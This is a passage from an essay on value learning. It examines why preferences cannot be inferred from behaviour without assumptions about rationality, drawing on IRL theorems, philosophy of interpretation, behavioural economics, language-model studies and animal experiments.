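- an optimist or pessimist
- an agent that feels gains and losses unequally and is less sensitive to large amounts
- an agent that cares about the best moment of an experience instead of the total
- an agent with too low a discount factor
- an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead
- a hyperbolic discounter

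They put these agents in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. The observer knew the agent's exact bias and had to choose among 64 possible reward functions. With 30 observed steps, every bias except the unequal treatment of gains and losses led to better inferences than perfect rationality when set to its most favourable strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

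Irrational agents can reveal more about their preferences than rational ones, as with the optimist near the hole, because a rational agent may do the same thing whatever it wants. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another is worth either 1 or 2. A perfect planner always takes the second action, so an observer cannot learn its value from the planner's behaviour. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 and 88 per cent if it is worth 2, so an observer can eventually tell which value is correct.

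The driving task shows the same effect. A simulated driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, without losing speed. The observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between the cars whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they leave the road to overtake the car in front. The observer's score corresponds to giving the correct weight a probability of 50 per cent for drivers who plan three steps ahead, 44 per cent for five steps and 25 per cent for seven, which is no better than guessing.

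These results depend on the observer knowing the bias. When the observer instead assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, it often inferred preferences so poorly that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases.

An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead with one that has a low discount factor also did less harm than treating either as Boltzmann-rational.

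### A short-sighted agent

One simulated agent shows both the benefit and the danger. It moves on a five-by-five icy grid with holes, a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, each worth between 0 and 4. The agent sometimes slips sideways, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10.

A rational agent takes the safe way round the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller, nearby reward is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward if it is worth anything. An observer who knows that the agent plans only five steps ahead can therefore learn from its route whether the nearby reward has any value.

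Now suppose the agent plans at most four steps ahead, so its calculations never include the distant reward, but the observer assumes it is Boltzmann-rational. We can estimate the resulting error by ignoring the ice and treating the agent's route as a single choice between the two rewards. Let the distant reward be worth 4 and the nearby one 1. If the observer initially considers every whole-number value from 0 to 4 equally likely for each reward, the correct pair is one of 25 and starts with a probability of 4 per cent.

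The agent goes to the nearby reward. An observer who knows about its short horizon concludes that this reward is worth more than 0. That leaves 20 combinations, so the probability of the correct one rises to 5 per cent, and the observer rightly remains uncertain about the distant reward.

With β = 10, the Boltzmann observer calculates that an agent with the true rewards would make this choice less than once in a trillion attempts, so it gives the correct combination almost no probability. It is 80 per cent sure that the nearby reward is worth more than the distant one, and assigns the other 20 per cent to a tie. A helper acting on this would fetch the nearby reward and lose 3, while a helper that ignored the behaviour and tossed a coin would lose 1.5 on average. Watching for longer makes this worse, as it did with Daniel's 20 days of cake.

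Inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality isn't robust to this agent's planner, because the agent's most frequent choice isn't its best one. The theorems and the simulations lead to the same conclusion here, and the example doesn't depend on enormous rewards.

### When the planner is unknown

Elsewhere the theorems and the experiments address different questions. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every possible reward function, so a single bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest analysing which reward functions are likely, but their negative results don't show how often an observer would go badly wrong. The experiments measure typical errors, but only for observers who already know most of what the agent might care about. Hong and colleagues' observers had one unknown number to find, and those in *Human irrationality* had at most three. So few unknowns leave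 little room for the large, offsetting rewards that the discounting theorem depends on.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about narrow tasks, such as inferring where a pilot wants to land. The theorems matter more if an observer has to use an agent's behaviour to infer everything it wants, because then nobody knows in advance which strange combinations of rewards to exclude.

Hong and colleagues' bound is little reassurance when an agent's planner is unknown. Calculating D requires comparing the agent's behaviour with what the model predicts for the agent's *true* rewards, which the researchers knew because they had set the task. An observer who doesn't know them can only test the model's predictions using the inferred rewards, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem those predictions can fit the behaviour perfectly even if both the planner and the rewards are wrong.

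Knowing what kind of mistakes the agent makes would help most, even without knowing how large they are. Skalse and Abate also recommend combining behaviour with other sources of information, and using helpers that allow for errors in the inferred rewards. If the kind of mistake is unknown, Boltzmann rationality is not a safe default, because it can leave an observer more confident and further from the truth than it was before seeing the agent act.

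## Who decides what counts as a mistake?

People constantly judge what others want and how clearly they are thinking, and these judgements mostly agree. In *Humans interpreting humans*, for example, Armstrong notes that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Hardly anyone disputes such claims, although behaviour alone can't justify them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

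Armstrong thinks humans' shared judgements about preferences and rationality come from evolution. Humans all judge others with much the same mental machinery, and it tends to be the machinery they use to judge themselves. My view of you therefore tends to match your view of yourself. He turns this into an explicit normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what those really are. He claims only that the model is informative, not that it is correct, because he accepts that such judgements vary between cultures and individuals.

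Shared machinery would also explain why these judgements help us predict people. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that our goals evolved together with the goals we think we have on reflection and with our expectations of how people with such goals behave. A mind without that history could predict our behaviour just as well by other means and still disagree with us about what we want.

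### A player who wants to lose

In the 2018 blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong imagines Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, perhaps because she wants money and expects to win, or perhaps because she wants Bob and expects to lose to him, which she would enjoy. We would normally find out from how she responds when Bob flirts, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards.

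These tests assume that Alice is human. Theorem 1 implies that an agent could want Bob but behave in every situation like the Alice who wants money. She would fold when she saw that Bob had the better hand, ignore his flirting, and tell her friends that she only plays to win. Armstrong considers such an agent perfectly plausible, but not human as we understand humans.

He concludes from this that inferring preferences is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because it would be enough to extract the assumptions people already use, without working out the right ones from first principles.

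A commenter asks why learning these assumptions should be any easier than learning the preferences directly. Armstrong answers that the assumptions are reusable. A system that knows how humans interpret one another can learn any human's values, whereas learning one person's values doesn't reveal anyone else's. He also regards the assumptions as part of the definition of human values. On his view, the ways people model each other's values exist in the world for a system to discover, but the values themselves don't.

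The reply in the discussion is that this saves work but doesn't make the problem conceptually easier. Suppose I think you want X, but with more time and information I would conclude that you want Y. A system that copies my present judgement will settle on X. To reach Y, it has to know how my reasoning goes wrong, so it needs a model of my errors as well as the model of your errors that I supply. Identifying the methods people use to infer preferences is then as hard as identifying the preferences themselves.

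Armstrong concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting what he calls *proto-preferences*, but he thinks both can be done. *Figuring out what Alice wants* defines a proto-preference as a mental model of a real or imagined situation, together with a label that marks something in it as better or worse. An observer would have to look for these labels inside the person's head, and would still have to assume that they correspond to the person's preferences.

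Someone also has to decide which of the labels in a person's brain count as that person's preferences. When I imagine what you are thinking, my brain contains a model of you, including the labels you would attach, but those labels aren't my preferences. Another decision is whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, although people's attitudes to their own reflexes do count. That seems sensible, but it is still a judgement about what to count.

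The objection is therefore correct, because extracting people's assumptions still requires someone to decide which of their judgements to trust. But Armstrong's point about reuse still holds, since one good decision would serve for billions of people. The objector also concludes that this seems the most promising approach to learning values.

### Regret and other labels

People also judge themselves. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tries out the assumption that expressions of regret reveal what a person wants. In one example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. Under the assumption, they prefer the sword. But this doesn't exclude a person who does everything backwards, who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and botches the lie.

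Observing more behaviour does help at this point. If the person can influence which gift arrives and tries to get the sword, they can't be doing everything backwards. They might still be competent with gifts and backwards in speech, but explaining that requires a more complicated planner. Over many similar experiments, a simplicity prior would come to favour the ordinary explanation.

The assumption is only sometimes true. For example, people say they love presents from a dear but formal relative even when they don't. A commenter imagines a "hyperregret disorder" whose sufferers regret every choice they make. Someone has to write in all these exceptions, and without a detailed account of when regret is genuine, the simplicity prior again can't separate biases from values. Armstrong also says such an assumption is neither correct nor incorrect in itself. We can only judge it by whether we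 find the resulting definition of the person's reward good.

Perhaps nobody needs a definition. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argues that we learn what a motive is from examples, as we learn what a doorknob is. Armstrong objects that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that we place on agents. The commenter then describes a new factory worker who hears a colleague say from time to time that the Big Machine is "flooping". The worker gradually connects the word with a certain noise, a loose belt and a slipped gear, and learns to use it, except in some unclear cases. An alien could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way and, after enough such phrases, learn "wants".

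This is compatible with Theorem 1, since the labels supply information that the behaviour lacks. It's also a realistic way to teach a machine how people talk about motives. But the alien learns to apply the word where we do, so if most of us wrongly describe Daniel as a cake-lover, the alien will too.

Examples of human motives may not help with other minds either. Armstrong points out that our ability to interpret one another also leads us to see motives in the weather, the stars and the stock market. He concludes that this ability depends on how humans happened to evolve, and that we and an alien species would misjudge each other however much information we had.

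This isn't a problem for his own project. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex* he writes that a rule for extracting human preferences may return anything for non-human agents, so its designers can build assumptions about humans into it. But then the rule can't be used to find out what a non-human wants, and a concept of value fitted to humans may be too narrow to describe those wants. Another commenter on the Alice post proposes starting from the more general idea that all preferences grow out of judgements about whether perception has reduced uncertainty. That idea could apply to any creature that perceives, but it doesn't settle whether Daniel's cake was a mistake.

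### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language faced the same problem decades earlier. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. What people say depends on what they believe and what their words mean, so the interpreter has to infer both from the same evidence.

Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. He argued that if we can't interpret a creature in this way, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs at all. In "Mental Events" (1970) he extended the principle to desires, so that we also look for an interpretation on which the person loves what is good.

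The principle of charity rules out the indifferent Daniel, who eats cake for no reason, and the cake-hater, who acts against every reason he has. The greedy pair is harder to rule out, because an agent that gets exactly what it wants at every step is fully rational. Charity rules it out only because we can't make sense of what the agent wants. If Daniel wants cake at lunchtime and equally wants to pay for its removal in the morning, we can't see what is good about either outcome.

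Davidson meant the principle of charity to apply to every mind, human or not. But he also argued that creatures without language have no beliefs, which excludes nearly all animals, and any remaining mind has to make sense by our standards.

Richard Grandy thought that the principle of charity credits people with too many true beliefs. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), he describes Paul, who arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. To make Paul right, we would have to say that he means the man in the garden.

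Under Grandy's *principle of humanity*, we instead look for the pattern of beliefs, desires and circumstances that most resembles our own. The glass would have fooled us, so we conclude that it fooled Paul. We reject all three degenerate pairs because none of them resembles anyone we know. We accept the impulsive salad-lover, since most of us have eaten sweet things we had meant to avoid.

This is very close to the assumption Armstrong attributes to everyone, and it has the same limit. Looking for the most human interpretation of a mind that doesn't resemble ours is likely to lead to errors. Stephen Stich accepts that, on his account, our ordinary ascriptions of belief are vague, depend on context and are relative to the observer. If the same is true of preferences, two observers with different kinds of mind could disagree about what Daniel wants without either being mistaken.

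In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about the inside of his head, and asks how they determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis holds that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should make sense of his behaviour, and should also be the ones he ought to have, given his evidence and training.

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis argued that the first requirement isn't enough, because perverse beliefs and desires can fit behaviour as well as sensible ones. The interpreter also needs a presumption in favour of the sensible ones. For example, we should attribute to someone a desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. This presumption rules out the reward function that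 rewards whatever Daniel does. Lewis's requirements could apply to a non-human only if we had some idea of what it ought to want.

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* applies most widely. In the passage Armstrong quotes, Dennett says we decide to treat an object as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. He applied this to animals, chess computers and even thermostats. In his view, anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in enough detail really has beliefs and desires.

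The intentional stance rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs because it assumes rationality. The greedy pair is no use here, since we would have to know what Daniel does before we could say what he wants. But Dennett explains a chess computer's malfunctions by how it is built, not by what it wants, so we can't use the stance to tell which of Daniel's actions reflect his wants and which are malfunctions.

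Armstrong objects that people take the intentional stance to predict an agent, but prediction isn't enough to help it. He imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts and manipulates humans perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong."

A commenter objects that this confuses preferences with the numbers we use to represent them. Some things are hotter than others, even though we could represent temperature equally simply on a scale where hotter things get higher numbers or on one where they get lower numbers. The analogy is fair, and it shows that Theorem 1 doesn't show that preferences are unreal. But we know which of two objects is hotter because heat flows from it to the other, and a policy contains nothing comparable to tell us what an agent prefers. The commenter appeals to how happiness and suffering feel, which is a different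 kind of evidence from behaviour.

### How economists draw the line

Economists need an answer to this question because they have to say whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally assumed that people are better off with what they choose. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep as much of this assumption as possible without ignoring psychology. They point out that some American visitors to Britain get run over because they look left before crossing, even when they know that the traffic comes from the right. It would be unreasonable to infer from this that they enjoy looking left or want to be hit.

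In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the available options and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the time of day or how the options are presented. An option x is *unambiguously chosen over* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition that counts. Daniel arranges in the morning to have salad but takes the cake at the table. If we treat both as choices between the two dishes, neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, and the theory does not rank them.

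It can rank them if we discard one set of choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence, other than the choices, that the person misunderstood the options, for example by failing to notice something. The tourists clearly meet this condition. Daniel knows he is eating cake, so whether his choice at the table counts depends on whether we treat giving in to temptation as a misunderstanding. That is a normative assumption about Daniel, which Bernheim and Rangel at least make explicit.

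Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin were more willing to infer mistakes from choices. In "Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis" (2007), they argue that some choices reveal an error once we make a modest assumption about what people care about. Suppose a fair coin has come up tails several times, and a gambler turns down a bet that pays $10 on tails for one that pays $9 on heads. If the gambler cares only about money, they must think heads has a probability of at least 10/19, or about 53 per cent. The real probability is 50 per cent, so the mistake costs them 50 cents on average.

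Someone who loves seeing heads would make the same bet without making a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin's assumption excludes that person, and few people would object. The assumption works because there is a correct belief about the odds to compare with the gambler's. There's no such benchmark for how much Daniel should care about this afternoon compared with next year.

In "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the attempt to find people's true preferences by removing their mistakes. They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the agent's true preferences should appear once the errors caused by the shell are removed. They find no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

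The main example Infante and colleagues use is also set in a cafeteria. A customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. They argue that even perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control would not determine which he would choose. He may feel more like eating whatever is in front of him, and he can reason correctly even if that feeling changes with the arrangement.

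This is as much a problem for inverse reinforcement learning as for economics, since splitting a person into a planner and a reward divides them in the same way. When Shah explained his own method on AXRP, he agreed with Filan that the human "planning module" belongs in scare quotes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

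People can still make mistakes even if this objection is right. On any reasonable account, the tourist who looks the wrong way wants to survive, whether or not they have a complete set of hidden preferences. But the objection does show that some questions about what a person really prefers may have no answer, so an observer who always gives one may sometimes be making it up.

### People disagree about rationality

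The agreement Armstrong relies on also has limits. The psychologist Joan Miller (1984), in "Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation", asked children and adults in Chicago and in the Indian city of Mysore to explain the actions of people they knew. American adults referred more to the person's character, and Indian adults more to the circumstances. In one case, a lawyer took an injured passenger to hospital after a motorcycle accident and then left for court, and the passenger died. Americans tended to call the lawyer irresponsible, while Indians tended to mention his duty to be in court.

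The younger children in the two cities differed much less, which suggests that people learn at least some of these assumptions from their culture. Miller studied how people explain behaviour in general, not how they judge whether it is rational. Still, an observer who thinks a man acted from bad character would give him a very different reward function than one who thinks he acted from duty.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested a rule of rationality directly in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). They used choices like these, which the economist Maurice Allais had devised:

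- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing
- an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's *independence* axiom. The two choices differ only in that both options in the first include an extra 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Under the axiom, that extra chance shouldn't affect which option a person prefers, because it comes with both. Savage himself chose inconsistently when he first saw the problem, then decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer. Allais didn't think people who chose this way were making a mistake.

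Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for and against the axiom and let them reconsider their choices. Most of those who had violated the axiom still violated it. Treating every violation as an error would therefore mean overruling people who had understood the argument for the axiom and rejected it. Some theorists side with these people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, which includes this axiom.

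More recent evidence is more favourable to Savage. In "When Choices Are Mistakes", Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries and pointed out any conflicts. Many people wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. The two studies used different procedures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest a reasonable rule, that an inconsistency is a mistake if the person wants to correct it after seeing it. This makes people the judges of their own errors. It also means that two people can make identical choices and only one of them be mistaken, as Savage and Allais would have agreed.

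### Language models as interpreters

People's writing already reflects many of the shared assumptions, so a language model may have absorbed them.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles, and compared the predictions with a large collection of real choices. The predictions followed expected value, the average payoff of each gamble, much more closely than the real choices did. In a second test, the researchers gave the models a person's choices and asked them to infer what that person preferred. The models' inferences correlated highly with those of human judges.

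These results are consistent because people also overestimate how rational others are. The models had learned how people *interpret* choices better than how people *make* them. All of these models are several generations old, so the size of their error is weak evidence about current ones.

Later work suggests that training can improve the predictions. In "A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition", Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by further training a Llama model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. That comparison tested prediction, so it doesn't show whether Centaur can identify which choices were mistakes.

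Making a model better at predicting people may make its judgements less like theirs. Suppose people blame a friend's losing bet on recklessness, while a model trained on how people gamble attributes it to a common misreading of small probabilities. The model is wrong if shared human judgement defines what counts as a mistake, but if people can be wrong about each other, its explanation may be more accurate than theirs. Most of us would probably want to see the reasons for that explanation before deciding, which means that we don't treat our first judgements as final.

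A language model is a useful source of assumptions about humans. It can suggest explanations that people recognise and would accept after reflection, although its suggestions may be biased towards the views of whoever wrote most of its training text. It is less useful for minds that nobody has successfully interpreted. Human writing often attributes anger, spite and gratitude to storms and animals, so a model that learns to interpret people from that writing can also learn to anthropomorphise.

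## What happens when a mind fails in ways humans do not?

A reflex for staying upright makes moths circle a lamp as if they wanted the light. For "Why flying insects gather at artificial light" (2024), Samuel Fabian, Yash Sondhi and colleagues filmed insects around lamps with high-speed cameras and found that the insects didn't steer straight towards the light. Flying insects keep themselves upright by turning their backs to the brightest part of their surroundings, which at night used to be the sky. Beside a lamp, this reflex tips them over and keeps bending their path around it.

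An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would see a moth at a lamp pass up thousands of chances to leave and conclude that it likes lamps very much. Accounting for more human biases wouldn't correct this mistake, because people don't have the reflex that keeps the moth there.

### What each assumption requires

Sometimes an assumption about humans has the right form for another animal and only the numbers have to change. If a pigeon chooses more erratically than a person, the observer can keep the Boltzmann formula and lower β. In other cases the formula itself is wrong. It may still fit the behaviour well, but the observer will misinterpret the fitted numbers.

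Discounting provides an example of each. James Mazur (1987), in "An Adjusting Procedure for Studying Delayed Reinforcement", let pigeons choose between 2 seconds of access to grain after a short delay and 6 seconds of access after a longer one. He adjusted the longer delay until a pigeon chose both equally often. If pigeons discount hyperbolically at a rate k, and value grain in proportion to the access time, this happens when

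2/(1 + k·d₁) = 6/(1 + k·d₂), so d₂ = 3·d₁ + 2/k

where d₁ and d₂ are the two delays. Each extra second of waiting for the small meal should then make the pigeon accept three more seconds for the large one. With a constant discount factor, it should accept only one more. Mazur's pigeons accepted more than one, as the hyperbola predicts. So the curve has roughly the shape that psychologists find in people, but pigeons discount food over seconds and people discount money over months. The observer only has to refit k.

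Monkeys also seem to discount over seconds, but Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden (2013) found a different reason for their choices in "Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting". Experimenters usually add a pause after the smaller reward, so that an animal can't get more by taking it and moving on quickly. Suppose one drop of juice comes after 1 second and a 5-second pause follows, while two drops come after 6 seconds with no pause. A monkey that wants as much juice as possible should wait for the two drops. If it overlooks the pause, though, it will think the smaller reward gives a drop per second and the larger one only a drop every three seconds.

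Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys greatly underestimated these pauses, and that they chose the larger reward more often when the pause was easier to notice. A discount curve can fit such choices, but its discount rate, k, partly measures the monkeys' mistake about time. A keeper who read k as impatience would give the monkeys small, quick rewards when they would rather have more juice.

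The most basic assumption is that an agent does better than chance at getting what it wants. Wayne Hershberger's "An Approach Through the Looking-Glass" (1986) describes an experiment in which this assumption fails for chicks. His apparatus moved a food bowl in the same direction as the chick and twice as fast, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. An observer who assumed they were competent would conclude that they wanted to drive the food away.

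We don't believe this, because hungry chicks eat from a bowl that stands still. Running towards food works almost everywhere chicks have lived, just as the moth's reflex works on a night without lamps. So it is safer to assume that an animal is competent in surroundings like those where it evolved or learned than in a new apparatus.

The table gives the conditions for the main assumptions used for humans, with a case in which each condition fails or looks doubtful.

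| Assumption | What must be true of the mind | Where it fails or looks doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | It never makes a mistake | Any animal that ever slips |
| Boltzmann rationality, Bradley–Terry comparisons | Its errors become rarer as the stakes grow and are unrelated to irrelevant features | Moths circle lamps even when it kills them |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Delay reduces value along a curve of known shape | Monkeys overlook the pause after a reward |
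| Short plans, confused goals and slips | It searches for ways to reach goals that the observer can list | A moth's path around a lamp leads to no goal |
| Boltzmann choice of a whole policy | It has stable habits that seldom cost it much | Chicks chase the bowl and never eat |
| Learned planner | It plans alike in similar tasks, and either we know some of its wants or it is nearly optimal | Chicks can eat from a still bowl but not from the moving one |
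| Values as means and ends | It values a few familiar things for their own sake, such as health | Pacific salmon stop eating on their way to spawn, and die soon afterwards |

### An agent that takes whatever comes first

Errors that follow an irrelevant feature are especially easy to mistake for preferences. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but four times in five it takes whichever option is listed first without comparing the two. Otherwise it compares them and takes B. If A is always listed first, the agent takes A 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, Boltzmann inference gives A an advantage of 1.39, the same as for Ruth's detour, but here the sign is wrong because the agent prefers B.

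If the order alternates, the agent still takes A 80 per cent of the time when A is first, but always takes B when B is first. Overall it takes A on 40 per cent of trials, so the inferred difference is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The observer now correctly concludes that the agent prefers B.

The inferred strength of the preference is still wrong. This agent never takes A after comparing the two, yet the formula implies only a mild preference for B. The inferred difference mostly reflects how often the agent compares the options. If it took the first option without comparing 19 times in 20, the difference would shrink to −0.10, although the agent would want B just as much as before.

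Alternating the order is easy, and people who test animals routinely swap sides because many animals get into the habit of going left or right. But experimenters can't deliberately balance a feature they haven't thought of, so they must first suspect that position matters. Two options may also differ in ways we can't perceive, since many birds see ultraviolet light and mice hear ultrasound.

The experimenter also had to decide that the position effect was an error. The agent may instead prefer whichever option comes first. Similarly, a rat that keeps turning left may not be paying attention, or it may like the dark and the left arm of the maze may be darker. An economist of the kind Rawat and Rust describe assumes that people choose optimally given things the researcher can't see, and so would have to count the effect as something the agent wants or knows.

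Whether the position effect is an error or a liking matters if someone has to give the agent either A in first place or B in second place. If it is an error, they should give it B. If it is a liking, they should probably give it A, which the agent takes four times out of five when A is first. Alternating the order doesn't help to tell which it is, because it averages out either one. With people, an experimenter can point out the pattern and see whether they want to change their choices, but this is much harder with a rat.

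### What a worm wants

Studies of real animals can test how well IRL carries over to other minds. In an early example, *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. Worms that grew up at 20°C with plenty of food later move towards 20°C, and worms that went hungry at that temperature avoid it. The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour.

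Their behavioural model changes the form of the Boltzmann formula to suit a worm:

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s)·exp(v(s′))

Here s is the worm's present state, s′ is its next one, v is the value of a state, and p describes where the worm would go if it simply kept moving. An indifferent worm carries on in roughly the same direction, rather than choosing each action equally often as an indifferent Boltzmann agent does. Since worms have no map of the plate, the model describes their state only by the temperature and how fast it is changing.

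For well-fed worms, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C. They also valued warming when they were too cold and cooling when they were too warm. A model that left out the rate of temperature change was significantly worse at predicting new movements. When the researchers ran the method on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, the pattern was always weaker than in the real data.

The researchers also applied the method to a strain of worms in which they had destroyed the AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature. The values inferred for these worms did not depend on how fast the temperature changed. This is good evidence that the method had found something real about how normal worms navigate.

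It is weaker evidence about what worms want. The worms without AFD neurons headed for the cold, and the method inferred that colder was always better for them. Destroying the neurons may have made them prefer cold, or they may still prefer 20°C but be unable to find it. The model can't represent the second possibility because it assumes that worms move optimally apart from their inertia, so it attributes any change in their behaviour to a change in their values.

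### Thirsty mice and curious mice

It is harder to say in advance what a mouse in a maze wants. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) uses recordings of mice that explored a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at the end of one path. Ten others had not been deprived of water, and their maze contained none.

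The model assumes a Boltzmann planner with an entropy bonus, but it lets rewards change over time. Each "goal map" assigns a reward to every location, and the weights on the maps drift as the mouse gets tired or less thirsty. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map that favoured the water and another that favoured home. Home became more rewarding than the water about six seconds into a trip. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map that made most of the maze more attractive than home. In both groups, it was much better than methods with fixed rewards at predicting trips not used to fit it.

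The water map also has support beyond the mice's movements, because the experimenters had made those mice thirsty. The explore map has no comparable support. A mouse that leaves home and wanders may enjoy exploring, but it may also be looking for food or an exit. Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred rewards depend on the mice following the Boltzmann formula. They also analysed only 407 similar trips out of more than 2,000, and *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) raises the concern that such selection introduces bias.

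Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, analysed the same labyrinth data assuming that what a mouse wants changes abruptly. Their model predicted unseen trips better than one that assumed gradual change. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors*, also let rewards and choices depend on what the animal did earlier, and report a further improvement over models without this memory.

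Giving the reward function more freedom can improve predictions, but it also allows the reward function to absorb the animal's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' other experiment illustrates the danger. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75 per cent of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The model divided the mice's behaviour into three "intentions":

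- *Exploitation*: stay after getting water, and switch after getting none. The mice were right 86 per cent of the time.
- *Disengaged*: stay after getting water, but choose at random after getting none. They were right 64 per cent of the time.
- *Exploration*: switch sides whatever happened last time. They were right 56 per cent of the time.

Each intention has its own reward function, and the model treats the mouse as Boltzmann-rational for whichever intention is active. In the model, a disengaged mouse that picks a spout at random after a failure is roughly indifferent between the spouts at that moment, not making a mistake. But the experimenters had kept these mice short of water, so it seems more likely that the mice wanted water throughout and sometimes stopped paying attention, as the label "disengaged" suggests. Both explanations predict the same choices. The number of intentions also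 depends partly on human judgement. The fit supported either two or three, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because that made more biological sense.

Researchers can measure an animal's brain as well as its movements. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from 159 sequences of short behaviours, such as sniffing and grooming, in mice exploring an arena without rewards. The inferred rewards had a correlation of around 0.3 with the dopamine other researchers had measured in the mice.

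The correlation with dopamine checks the inferred rewards against something other than behaviour, but it is a modest check, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Dopamine is also not a direct measure of reward. Many neuroscientists think it signals how much better or worse things went than the animal expected. And if dopamine makes a mouse repeat whatever it has just done, rewards inferred from repeated behaviour will correlate with dopamine whether or not the mouse wants to do those things.

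### Sensible choices based on false beliefs

A different approach attributes an animal's errors to its beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) assume that an animal has flawed beliefs about the world and acts optimally given those beliefs, which they call "rational but not optimal" behaviour. Their method infers both the beliefs and the rewards.

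Their test is a virtual task called "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on the ground, and the animal must steer to it from memory, judging its own speed by how the ground seems to move past. It gets a reward if it stops close enough. The researchers first train a neural network to perform the task optimally for many combinations of beliefs and rewards, then look for the combination that best explains the animal's path.

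Suppose a monkey keeps stopping short of its target. It may overestimate its speed and think it has arrived, or it may find steering so tiresome that it settles for a smaller chance of a reward. Someone who wanted to help should correct its sense of speed in the first case and make the joystick easier to move in the second. The method can distinguish the two if they lead to different patterns over many trials, for example because a misjudged speed matters more for distant targets. But this works only if the monkey makes no other kind of mistake. A habit of letting go of the joystick too early would show up as a false belief or an unusual dislike of steering.

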